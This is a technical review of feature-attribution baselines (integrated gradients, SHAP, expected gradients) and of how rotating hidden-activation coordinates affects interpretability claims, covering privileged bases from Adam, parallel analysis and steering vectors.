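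What a baseline should represent depends on the data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses two baselines to explain a network that detects depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One is zero, which represents no signal at all. The other is random noise with the same mean and variance as the training recordings, which keeps their general statistics but removes any pattern in time. Attributions measured against noise come closer to showing which rhythms mattered, while those measured against zero also include the effect of there being a signal at all.

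In physical systems, a convenient baseline may be a state that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. The all-zero state solves the equations, but it is unstable and lies away from the states the system normally takes. The mean state can have a similar problem, particularly in systems with many variables.

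One way to avoid relying on a single odd baseline is to average over many. Expected gradients draws baselines from a distribution $D$, usually the training data, and averages their scores:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The scores now add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. A black pixel can get credit because most of the baseline images are not black at that position. But someone still has to choose $D$, and the average hides how much the scores vary between baselines. In the $x_1x_2$ example, averaging over $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ gives scores of 1.5 and 4.5, although $x_1$ scores 3 against the first baseline and 0 against the second.

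Another approach defines absence by the model's output. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the model has no preference between classes. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and uses a further criterion to pick the best one for each input. They tested it only on synthetic data. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, use the maximum-entropy prediction as the reference, which gives every class the same probability. Their method starts from the input and alters it step by step to move the prediction towards that even split, adding up gradients along the way.

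Requiring a neutral output is easier to justify than choosing a black image, but more than one baseline can meet that requirement. If 0 is the neutral output of $x_1x_2$, every point on either axis qualifies, including the three baselines above, which give three different attributions. Morasso and colleagues' second criterion and the rules that guide each step in *FRInGe* determine which such point becomes the baseline.

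### A test that shifts the data

A baseline can also change unintentionally. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in images with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0.

Instead of training again, they copied the network and adjusted only the constants, called biases, that its first layer adds. Suppose a first-layer neuron computes $w^\top x+b$, and the data shift by a vector $m$. If we replace the bias $b$ with $b-w^\top m$, the neuron computes

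$$w^\top(x+m)+b-w^\top m=w^\top x+b,$$

which is what it computed before. Everything after the first layer is then identical too. The two networks have the same weights and the same gradients, and they make the same prediction for every digit, with 98.3% accuracy. (Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because the networks expect different inputs and so are different functions.) Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should also be the same, and call this requirement input invariance.

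The plain gradient passed the test. Gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the pixel's value, failed because the pixel values had changed. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a "black" baseline, filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. Deep Taylor Decomposition sends the output's score back through the network one layer at a time, relative to a reference point for each neuron. It failed with a reference point of zero but passed with PatternAttribution, a version that calculates the reference point from how the data vary. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's maps over noisy copies of the input, passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

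The $x_1x_2$ example shows why the zero baseline failed. If we store the first feature as $u_1 = x_1 - 1$, the input $(2,3)$ becomes $(1,3)$ and the function becomes $(u_1+1)x_2$. The baseline $(0,0)$ in the new encoding is the point $(1,0)$ in the old one, so the scores change from 3 and 3 to 1.5 and 4.5. In the digit images, a baseline of zeros was entirely black before the shift and entirely white after it.

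Kindermans and colleagues then tried shifts that vary from pixel to pixel. They added a checkerboard to every image and corrected the biases as before. Now the black baseline failed as well, because an image filled with the new lowest value is no longer the old black image plus the shift. The checkerboard appeared in the maps. Next they drew a cat and worked out the shift that would make gradient times input produce the cat for one chosen digit. If $\hat s$ is the desired map, that shift is

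$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\partial f/\partial x}-x,$$

since the shifted image is $x+m$, and multiplying it by the gradient gives $\hat s$. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. A cat showed up in the maps from gradient times input, from integrated gradients with either baseline, and from Deep Taylor Decomposition with a zero reference. PatternAttribution passed every version of the test. Anyone looking at these maps would notice a cat, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar distortion in audio or text might go unnoticed.

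Whether this result shows that integrated gradients is unreliable depends on how the requirement is stated. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a similar requirement, that attributions should stay the same when the input, the baseline and the model are all converted together, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients meets this requirement because a shift cancels in $x_i-x'_i$, and a change of units cancels between that factor and the slope. If Kindermans and colleagues had also added the checkerboard to the black baseline, the map would not have changed.

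So the problem comes from specifying the baseline by a rule, such as "all zeros" or "the lowest pixel value", instead of as a particular input. It is still serious in practice, because many implementations use a zero baseline by default, as Sarpong and Commey note, and analysts routinely shift data before training. Higgs and colleagues give the standard case, in which an analyst subtracts the mean from each variable and divides by its spread. Zero, which meant "none" in the raw data, then means "average". An analyst can therefore change the baseline by editing one line of data preparation, without changing the explanation software.

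The test also covers only shifts, so a method that passes may still be affected by other changes of encoding. If we store age in months instead of years and rewrite the model to match, the plain gradient for age falls to a twelfth of its value, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero stays the same.

### How SHAP fills in missing features

Shapley values need an output $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of known features, but most models cannot run with the other features left blank. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish three ways to fill the gaps:

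$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S}),\qquad v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v(S)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

When only the features in a set $S$ are known, baseline Shapley takes the values of the remaining features, $\bar S$, from one fixed input. Random baseline Shapley takes them from an input drawn at random and averages the model's output over the draws. Conditional Shapley averages the output only over inputs that share the explained input's values for the features in $S$.

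The first two versions can create impossible cases, such as a married two-year-old, and evaluate the model on them. The conditional version avoids this, but it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $f(x,y)=y^2$ and the case to explain is $x=5$, $y=5$. This case is very rare. In almost all others, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average output is about 2.5. Learning that $x=5$ reveals that $y=5$, which raises the expected output from about 2.5 to 25. Learning $y$ first has the same effect. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets the whole increase of about 22.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a conditional Shapley value of about 11.25, even though $x$ does not appear in the formula. The first two versions give $x$ a score of zero.

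Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model uses only three of the ten features, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. The conditional version was also extremely sensitive to noise. If a tiny random error makes every measurement unique, any single feature is enough to identify the patient, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit and every feature ends up with the same score. Counting nearby patients as matches reduces this problem, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be, and they found no clear way to decide that.

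The two versions agree only when the features are independent, and researchers disagree about which is best. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend filling in missing features regardless of the known ones, arguing that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland defend the conditional version for risk management, because the alternative evaluates the model on cases that never arise. The conditional version is a poor choice for checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature, since it can attribute part of a decision to a feature the model ignores, but it is the right one for measuring how much someone could infer about the model's decision from that feature.

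This weakens the mathematical case for Shapley values. The four requirements single out one way to share the credit once $v$ is given, but they do not determine $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi think the variety of versions ends up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They recommend baseline Shapley and support it with its own uniqueness result, but the baseline still has to be chosen.

Two methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, baseline Shapley gives each feature ½, because it averages over both orders of changing the features from 0 to 1, and whichever changes second gets all the credit. Integrated gradients gives ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$, because the output is more sensitive to $x_1$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

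### Measuring the effect on photographs

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the baseline matters for three methods that all satisfy completeness but follow different paths from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients follows a straight line. Guided integrated gradients moves first along the features with the smallest slopes, to avoid erratic regions. Spectral integrated gradients, which the paper introduces, adds the large structures of the image before the fine detail.

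The experiment used 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and a network called ResNet18. Each map was graded by adding pixels in the order of their scores, then removing them in the same order, while tracking the network's confidence in its answer. The grade is the difference between the two results, and higher is better.

| Method | Black baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
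|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral method ranks first with a black or blurred baseline, but the guided method beats it with a mean baseline. The guided method does worse than plain integrated gradients with a blurred baseline.

The spectral method leads plain integrated gradients by 0.189 with a black baseline, but by only 0.010 with a blurred one. Kim and colleagues used a black baseline for both methods in their main comparison, so much of the advantage they report may come from how badly plain integrated gradients does with black. Anyone using integrated gradients on photographs could get most of the improvement by changing only the baseline.

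Kim and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the choice of baseline because its grade varies by only 0.032 across baselines, compared with 0.147 for integrated gradients. This shows the maps are about equally good by this measure, but two maps can get the same grade while highlighting different pixels. The grade also depends on a baseline of its own, the value that replaces a removed pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves for linear models that this value can change which method gets the best grade.

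Morasso and colleagues list studies from other fields that compared several baselines, using brain scans, climate data and credit card data. The brain and climate studies likewise found that the attributions changed with the baseline. No baseline has proved best in general. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared black, blurred, noisy and data-based baselines and did not name a best one, partly because nobody knows what the correct attribution map for a real network looks like.

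### What a score implies about changing a feature

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, we cannot in general conclude from a positive score that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a score of zero that changing the feature would do nothing. People often draw both conclusions when they read attribution scores.

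In a model with one feature, completeness requires the feature's score to equal $f(x)-f(x')$, the total change in output from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. This score doesn't show whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased slightly from its input value. For example, let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. The model $f(x)=x$ gives a score of 1, and so does a model that rises as $3x$ up to $x=0.5$ and then falls as $2-x$. But increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

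The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose an analyst wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value, for example that it rises or that it falls. The analyst sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when that one is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. Then, for every decision rule,

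$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with ½ for both, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem requires the method to be complete and to be linear in the sense that, in an additive model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own term. The baseline must also put some weight outside the interval around the current value of feature $j$. When the baseline is the training data, a single example outside the interval is enough. The model class must include functions that behave in any given way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. The proof then builds two models that behave differently near the input and adjusts their behavior far from it so that their scores are the same.

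The theorem is about what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

The theorem's guarantee concerns the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the data or the training procedure might make attributions more informative in practice. They therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and checked whether the scores could predict if raising or lowering a feature would give a higher output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both tasks. The plain gradient and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but on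 images, where the tests used individual pixels, every method was about as good as guessing. These results make it hard to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant in practice, though a single pixel is a severe test, since few people use saliency maps to predict the effect of changing one pixel.

The theorem does not apply to some questions. For linear models, most attribution methods recover the model's behaviour correctly. For small enough changes to a feature, the plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to that feature, since the gradient does not depend on a baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeatedly changing the feature and rerunning the model to see what happens. Completeness also still holds, so the scores correctly divide up the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

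### When the baseline states a question

That last point underlies the main defence of baselines, which is that different baselines answer different questions. Higgs and colleagues see choosing the baseline explicitly as an advantage, because readers then know which question a score answers, but they acknowledge that a good baseline can be hard to choose.

Experiments by Higgs and colleagues on the Lorenz system support this view. When they used the mean state as the baseline for both integrated gradients and SHAP, the two methods gave similar answers and ranked the same variable first. Methods that measure different quantities disagreed much more. The plain gradient measures how sensitive the forecast is to a small change, while gradient times input measures how much each variable contributes compared with zero. With the signs of the scores included, these two kinds of method were almost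 uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02). Higgs and colleagues also computed the corresponding quantities directly from the equations, without the network, and each one resembled the results of the methods that share its definition. At least in this small system, much of the apparent disagreement between explanations arose because the methods were measuring different quantities.

The defence works well when someone has a comparison in mind. Suppose $x_1$ in the $x_1x_2$ example is the price at a market stall and $x_2$ is the number of items sold, so the output is the day's takings. The baseline $(2,0)$ is a day with the same price and no sales, and crediting all 6 to the number of items sold is correct. The baseline $(0,0)$ is a day when both the price and the number of items sold were zero. The equal split is correct for this baseline too, but it is hard to see why anyone would want that comparison.

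Higgs and colleagues suggest that weather forecasters use the usual conditions for the date, a reference forecast, or another run of the same forecast as the baseline. Comparing a forecast with the usual conditions could explain why tomorrow will be unusually hot, while comparing it with another run could explain why the two differ. Martino and Tschiatschek note that their reference prediction can favour a chosen rival class, which would help a doctor who wants to know why a model diagnosed one disease instead of another.

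The defence is much weaker for the killer whale. Someone who asks which parts of the photograph led to the label isn't asking how the photograph differs from a black screen. The black screen was a software default, and as a side effect the whale's black skin gets no credit. In the cat experiment, nobody intended a comparison. The baseline changed because the pixel values changed, and calling the result an answer to a different question would excuse any map.

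Interpreting an attribution also fails when the baseline is sensible but the conclusion isn't about that baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues that used Shapley values to measure how each eligibility rule for a clinical trial affected the hazard ratio, a measure of how well the treatment improved survival. The study concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio".

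A Shapley value near zero can also result from effects that cancel. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a trial applies the corresponding rule and 0 if it does not, and let the outcome be $x_1(x_2-\tfrac12)$. Adding the first rule changes the outcome by −½ if the second is absent and by +½ if it is present, so the average is zero. But if a trial applies both rules, dropping the first lowers the outcome by ½. To find out whether dropping a rule matters, the researchers would have to drop it and recompute the hazard ratio.

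## Rotating the coordinates of hidden activations

Unlike input columns, the coordinates of a network's hidden activations have no names, and in much of the network the architecture does not determine where the axes point. As in the earlier example of $(3,4)$ and $(5,0)$, we can replace an activation $h$ with $Rh$ for a rotation $R$, and the next weights $W$ with $WR^{-1}$, without changing any output. A claim about "coordinate 7" can therefore be true of one copy of a model and false of another copy that behaves identically. The architecture limits which changes of coordinates are possible, and training can give some axes a special role even where the architecture does not.

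### Where the symmetry holds

To rotate the residual stream, we have to change the whole transformer at once. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, list the changes matrix by matrix. Every matrix that reads from the stream, including the output matrix at the end, gets $R^{-1}$ on its input side. Every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings at the start, gets $R$ on its output side. All layers must use the same $R$ because each layer adds its output to the same running vector.

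Whether this works exactly depends on how the model normalises that vector before each layer. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so normalising before or after the rotation gives the same result. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. That step depends on the axes, but we can first absorb the gains into the next weight matrix, and the symmetry then holds exactly for every rotation.

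LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the entries. This turns $(3,3)$ into $(0,0)$. If we first rotate $(3,3)$ by 45 degrees to $(0,4.24)$, subtracting the mean gives $(-2.12,2.12)$ instead. Karasan therefore allows only rotations that leave the all-ones direction unchanged. But when Gong and colleagues applied unrestricted rotations to a small, untrained transformer with LayerNorm, its predictions changed very little. The predictions changed much more when each matrix got a different rotation.

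Nonlinear functions that act on each neuron separately break the symmetry more seriously. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns $(-1,1)$ into $(0,1)$. If we first rotate $(-1,1)$ by 45 degrees, it becomes $(-1.41,0)$, which ReLU turns into $(0,0)$. Adjusting later weights cannot recover the lost information. We can still renumber the neurons without changing the network's output, as long as we reorder the weights to match. With ReLU, we can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

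| Place in the network | Changes of coordinates that keep the function the same |
|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains absorbed | Any rotation or reflection, shared by all layers |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones direction fixed |
| Neurons in an MLP with ReLU | Renumbering, and rescaling by positive numbers |
| Activation that only a linear layer reads | Any invertible linear map, inserted as an extra step |

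### A rotation and a shear in two dimensions

Suppose one neuron is active only for pictures of dogs and another only for pictures of cars. A dog gives the activation $(1,0)$ and a car gives $(0,1)$. A rotation by 45 degrees changes these to

$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.71\\0.71\end{pmatrix},\qquad R\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.71\\0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

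The first coordinate is now positive for dogs and negative for cars, and the second is positive for both. Someone who named the coordinates by looking at pictures would find two mixed units instead of a dog unit and a car unit. A later layer with weights $(2,0)$ outputs 2 for dogs and 0 for cars. Rotating its weights to $(1.41,1.41)$ keeps those outputs the same.

The dog detector still exists as the direction $(0.71,0.71)$, still at right angles to the car direction. The only change is that the concepts no longer line up with the axes.

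Other invertible maps also change angles. Researchers often measure how similar two activations are by their cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ it is 0. Now apply the shear

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which leaves $(1,0)$ alone and moves $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$. The cosine becomes $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. If we replace the later layer's weights $(2,0)$ with $(2,0)S^{-1}=(2,-2)$, it still outputs 2 for dogs and 0 for cars. Dogs and cars are unrelated in one version and fairly similar in the other, and nothing in the outputs favours either.

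Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible map before the final linear layer of two small image classifiers and undid it in that layer's weights, which left every prediction the same. The cosine similarity of two activations changed by an average of 0.13 in the network that recognises digits and 0.05 in the one that recognises objects. Cain also listed each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after the map. In both networks, shared neighbours made up an average of 72% of all neighbours on either list. This means that about eight of the ten stayed, so Cain's conclusion that 28% of the neighbours changed is too high.

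These results do not carry over to the residual stream of a transformer. A shear changes the lengths of vectors, and normalisation divides by length, so the later weights cannot undo the shear exactly. Only rotations and reflections can be undone exactly there, and these preserve every cosine. A cosine measured in the residual stream is therefore safer than one measured just before a linear readout, but its stability doesn't show that the network uses the angle.

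### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a trained network's neurons are more meaningful than other directions in its activation space. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they are not. At the time, researchers usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single neurons and for random directions $v$, choosing the images whose activations in that layer had the largest inner product with $v$. They used a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs. The images for a random direction shared a theme, such as digits with a loop at the lower left, just as the images for a neuron did. They concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in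 individual neurons.

But they judged the images by eye and looked only at those furthest along each direction. Similar images have similar activations, so the images furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual judgement with a count. They assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these regions with the labelled ones. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the two sets of regions was more than 4% of their union. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

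Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the original ones. If meaningful directions were everywhere, the two counts should have been about the same. The count fell steadily as the rotation grew. A network that first undoes the rotation classifies images exactly as before, so the drop is not due to lost information. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up, also found a significant drop in AlexNets trained on two other collections of images.

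The 4% threshold is lenient, and the count misses any concept that nobody labelled. Neither problem explains the drop, because the test was the same for both versions of the layer.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether later layers could adapt to a rotation. They rotated the inputs to a layer's nonlinearity in an image classifier with 92% accuracy, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. When they did this for one layer after another, accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. The axes of a nonlinear layer are therefore not interchangeable, though separately trained networks do not learn the same ones.

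The evidence now favours treating the neurons of such a layer as special directions, but a neuron need not stand for one concept. Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to several unrelated kinds of text, even though it lies on an axis that the architecture singles out.

### Outliers and the Adam optimizer

A basis is the set of axes we use to write a vector as coordinates. Researchers call a basis privileged if the architecture or training singles out its axes, so that a rotation would change the network or its statistics. The architecture doesn't privilege a basis for the residual stream, at least with RMSNorm. Yet Tim Dettmers found that in large language models, a few residual stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature should be spread over many coordinates.

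Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated this in a language model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values at some point. To test for a privileged basis without choosing a cut-off, they used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. For the $d$ coordinates $x_i$ of one activation, with mean $\mu$, it is

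$$\kappa=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^4}{\Big(\frac1d\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2\Big)^2}.$$

If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates should look normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A high kurtosis is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features in a privileged basis could happen to have normally distributed activations.

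They then ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, since replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers. They also ruled out rounding error, which might have favoured keeping large and small numbers in separate coordinates. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, and models trained with rotations built in between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original. In those models the kurtosis of the stream stayed near 3. When all the layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates that the layers worked in.

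The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard algorithm for training language models. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. If the first gradient is $(3,4)$, Adam moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction $(1,1)$. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes $(5,0)$, Adam moves along $(1,0)$, which is the direction $(0.6,0.8)$ in the original axes. Gradient descent would follow the same path in both cases.

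Elhage and colleagues only provisionally attributed the privileged basis to Adam, after ruling out other explanations. Caples and Neuhaus later tested this directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. With gradient descent, the kurtosis stayed at about 3, the value for a normal distribution, while with Adam it rose more than 100 above that. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

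Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found similar results in versions of GPT-2, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for gradient descent. But their models trained with gradient descent were worse, which makes the comparison less conclusive, so they also ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. Combined with a change to the attention mechanism, this reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse.

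Adam may not fully explain the outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that models trained with Adam can have much smaller activations if their architecture provides another way to do the rescaling that outliers otherwise do. Large values may therefore have a use, and Adam may mainly be the reason they lie on the coordinate axes. But they need not represent concepts. Kaul and colleagues point out that outliers appear in the same coordinates whatever the input, and suspect that these coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input.

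*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that an arbitrary choice of coordinates can affect which network training produces. An attention head compares positions by taking inner products of query and key vectors, so applying the same rotation to both leaves the head's function unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially differed only by such rotations. With gradient descent, the two stayed equivalent apart from numerical noise. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine the heads' comparisons differed by 56%. Adam's updates depend on how the coordinates are rotated, but not on their order or signs.

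Muon, a newer optimizer, treats Singh's rotated copies alike, as gradient descent does. Replacing Adam with Muon may therefore remove the residual stream's privileged axes. However, Gong and colleagues note that developers who use such optimizers often keep Adam-style updates for the embeddings and the output matrix, which also connect to the stream.

Some special directions do not depend on the choice of axes. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied the direction that the output matrix assigns to the token a model is about to predict. In all 18 models tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the variation most closely tied to this direction occupied few dimensions, and disturbing that variation changed the generated text immediately. This direction rotates with the residual stream, so a claim about it still holds after a rotation,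 unlike a claim about a coordinate with outliers.

### A component count that depends on the axes

A statistic can also depend on the choice of coordinates even if it doesn't refer to any particular one. To decide whether a text contains the evidence for an answer, Karasan's study relies on parallel analysis, a standard way to find how many components of a data set stand out from noise. The data form a matrix $X$ with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and each column has mean zero. The covariance matrix is $C=X^\top X/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Its eigenvalues, ordered from largest to smallest, are the variances along the principal components.

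To estimate how large an eigenvalue could be by chance, parallel analysis shuffles each column separately, which keeps the column's values but breaks the connections between columns. It computes the eigenvalues for 50 such shuffles and uses the 95th percentile for each component as that component's threshold. It keeps components from the largest down, stopping at the first that doesn't exceed its threshold.

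The problem is that shuffling removes the off-diagonal entries of $C$ on average and leaves the diagonal alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{shuffled}}]=\operatorname{diag}(C).$$

A rotation keeps the eigenvalues of $C$ but changes its diagonal. Take data that vary in one direction only. With that direction along the first axis, and again after a 45-degree rotation, the covariance matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

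Both have eigenvalues 4 and 0. In the first case, shuffling always gives a largest eigenvalue of 4, so the observed 4 doesn't exceed the threshold and the procedure finds no components. In the second, the largest eigenvalue after shuffling is around 2 if there are enough tokens, so the observed 4 exceeds the threshold and the procedure finds one component. More shuffles would make each threshold estimate more precise but wouldn't bring the two thresholds closer together.

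Karasan tested five language models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on questions about company filings, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Each question came with two texts, only one of which contained the evidence for the answer. The procedure counted the components in a text's activations, measured how much of the answer's activations lay within those components, and applied a threshold to this score to produce a decision. Karasan applied five rotations to each model, adjusted the weights, and checked on test prompts that the outputs stayed the same.

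The main results come from two versions of the procedure:

| Version | What changed after rotation |
|---|---|
| Columns centred only | 1,141 of 1,200 component counts |
| Columns also scaled to equal variance | Median of 79% of component counts and 26% of decisions |

The first version isolates the mechanism. The eigenvalues of the data and the random seed for the shuffles stayed the same, so the counts could change only because the reference depends on the axes. The second version is the full procedure. Scaling suppresses that mechanism by making the diagonal entries equal, but the scaling itself depends on the axes. Karasan doesn't separate the remaining effects, so the first result does not explain the 26%.

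Sampling noise doesn't explain these changes. Karasan reran the shuffles with another seed, though only once, and this changed 74 of 1,200 counts (about 6%) and no decisions. For the same models and questions, rotation changed a median of 76% of counts and 29% of decisions.

Rotation often changed the counts, but not by much. In the full procedure, the median count was 39 before rotation and 37 after it, and the median change was 2. That could be acceptable to someone who needs only a rough number of components. The decisions are a bigger problem, because roughly one in four depended on the choice of coordinates, which has no effect on the model's answers.

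As Karasan notes, some compression methods rotate models in practice. QuaRot and SpinQuant, for example, rotate the residual stream so that its numbers are easier to store at low precision. Training with Adam may make the original axes less arbitrary than the theory suggests. That would support reading the count as a fact about one set of stored weights, but not as a fact about what the model computes or what the text contains.

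A better way of shuffling won't solve the problem. Karasan proves that no reference built only from the data can preserve the distribution of values in every coordinate, rotate along with the data, and change the covariance. A reference that does the first two preserves the distribution along every direction, because any direction can serve as an axis. Those distributions determine the data set up to the order of its rows, so the covariance must stay the same. The theorem assumes that all rotations are allowed, so it covers models with RMSNorm but not those with LayerNorm.

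Ignoring the distributions of individual coordinates does little harm to detection here. Karasan built two scores from inner products alone, and rotation changed them by less than one part in ten million. In a random pair of texts, one with the evidence and one without, the better score ranked the text with the evidence higher 71% of the time, compared with 70% for parallel analysis (medians over models and subjects). Neither is an impressive detector, since ranking the texts by the probability the model assigned to the answer achieved 69%.

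### Steering vectors

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. To make a model more formal, researchers usually subtract its average activations on informal prompts from its average on formal ones, then add a multiple $\alpha$ of this difference, $v$, while the model writes. Even if this works, $v$ may not be the model's formality direction.

Rotation is no obstacle here. If $h$ becomes $Rh$, we can steer with $Rv$, because $R(h+\alpha v)=Rh+\alpha Rv$. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, describe an ambiguity that remains after we fix the coordinates and the weights. Let $o(h)$ be the scores that the model gives to every possible next token, and let $J$ be the matrix of their slopes with respect to $h$. For small $\alpha$,

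$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv.$$

If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0=0$, then adding any multiple of $v_0$ to $v$ doesn't change its effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, steering with $(1,0)$ has the same effect as steering with $(1,5)$, so we can't tell from any test of the model's outputs which one represents formality.

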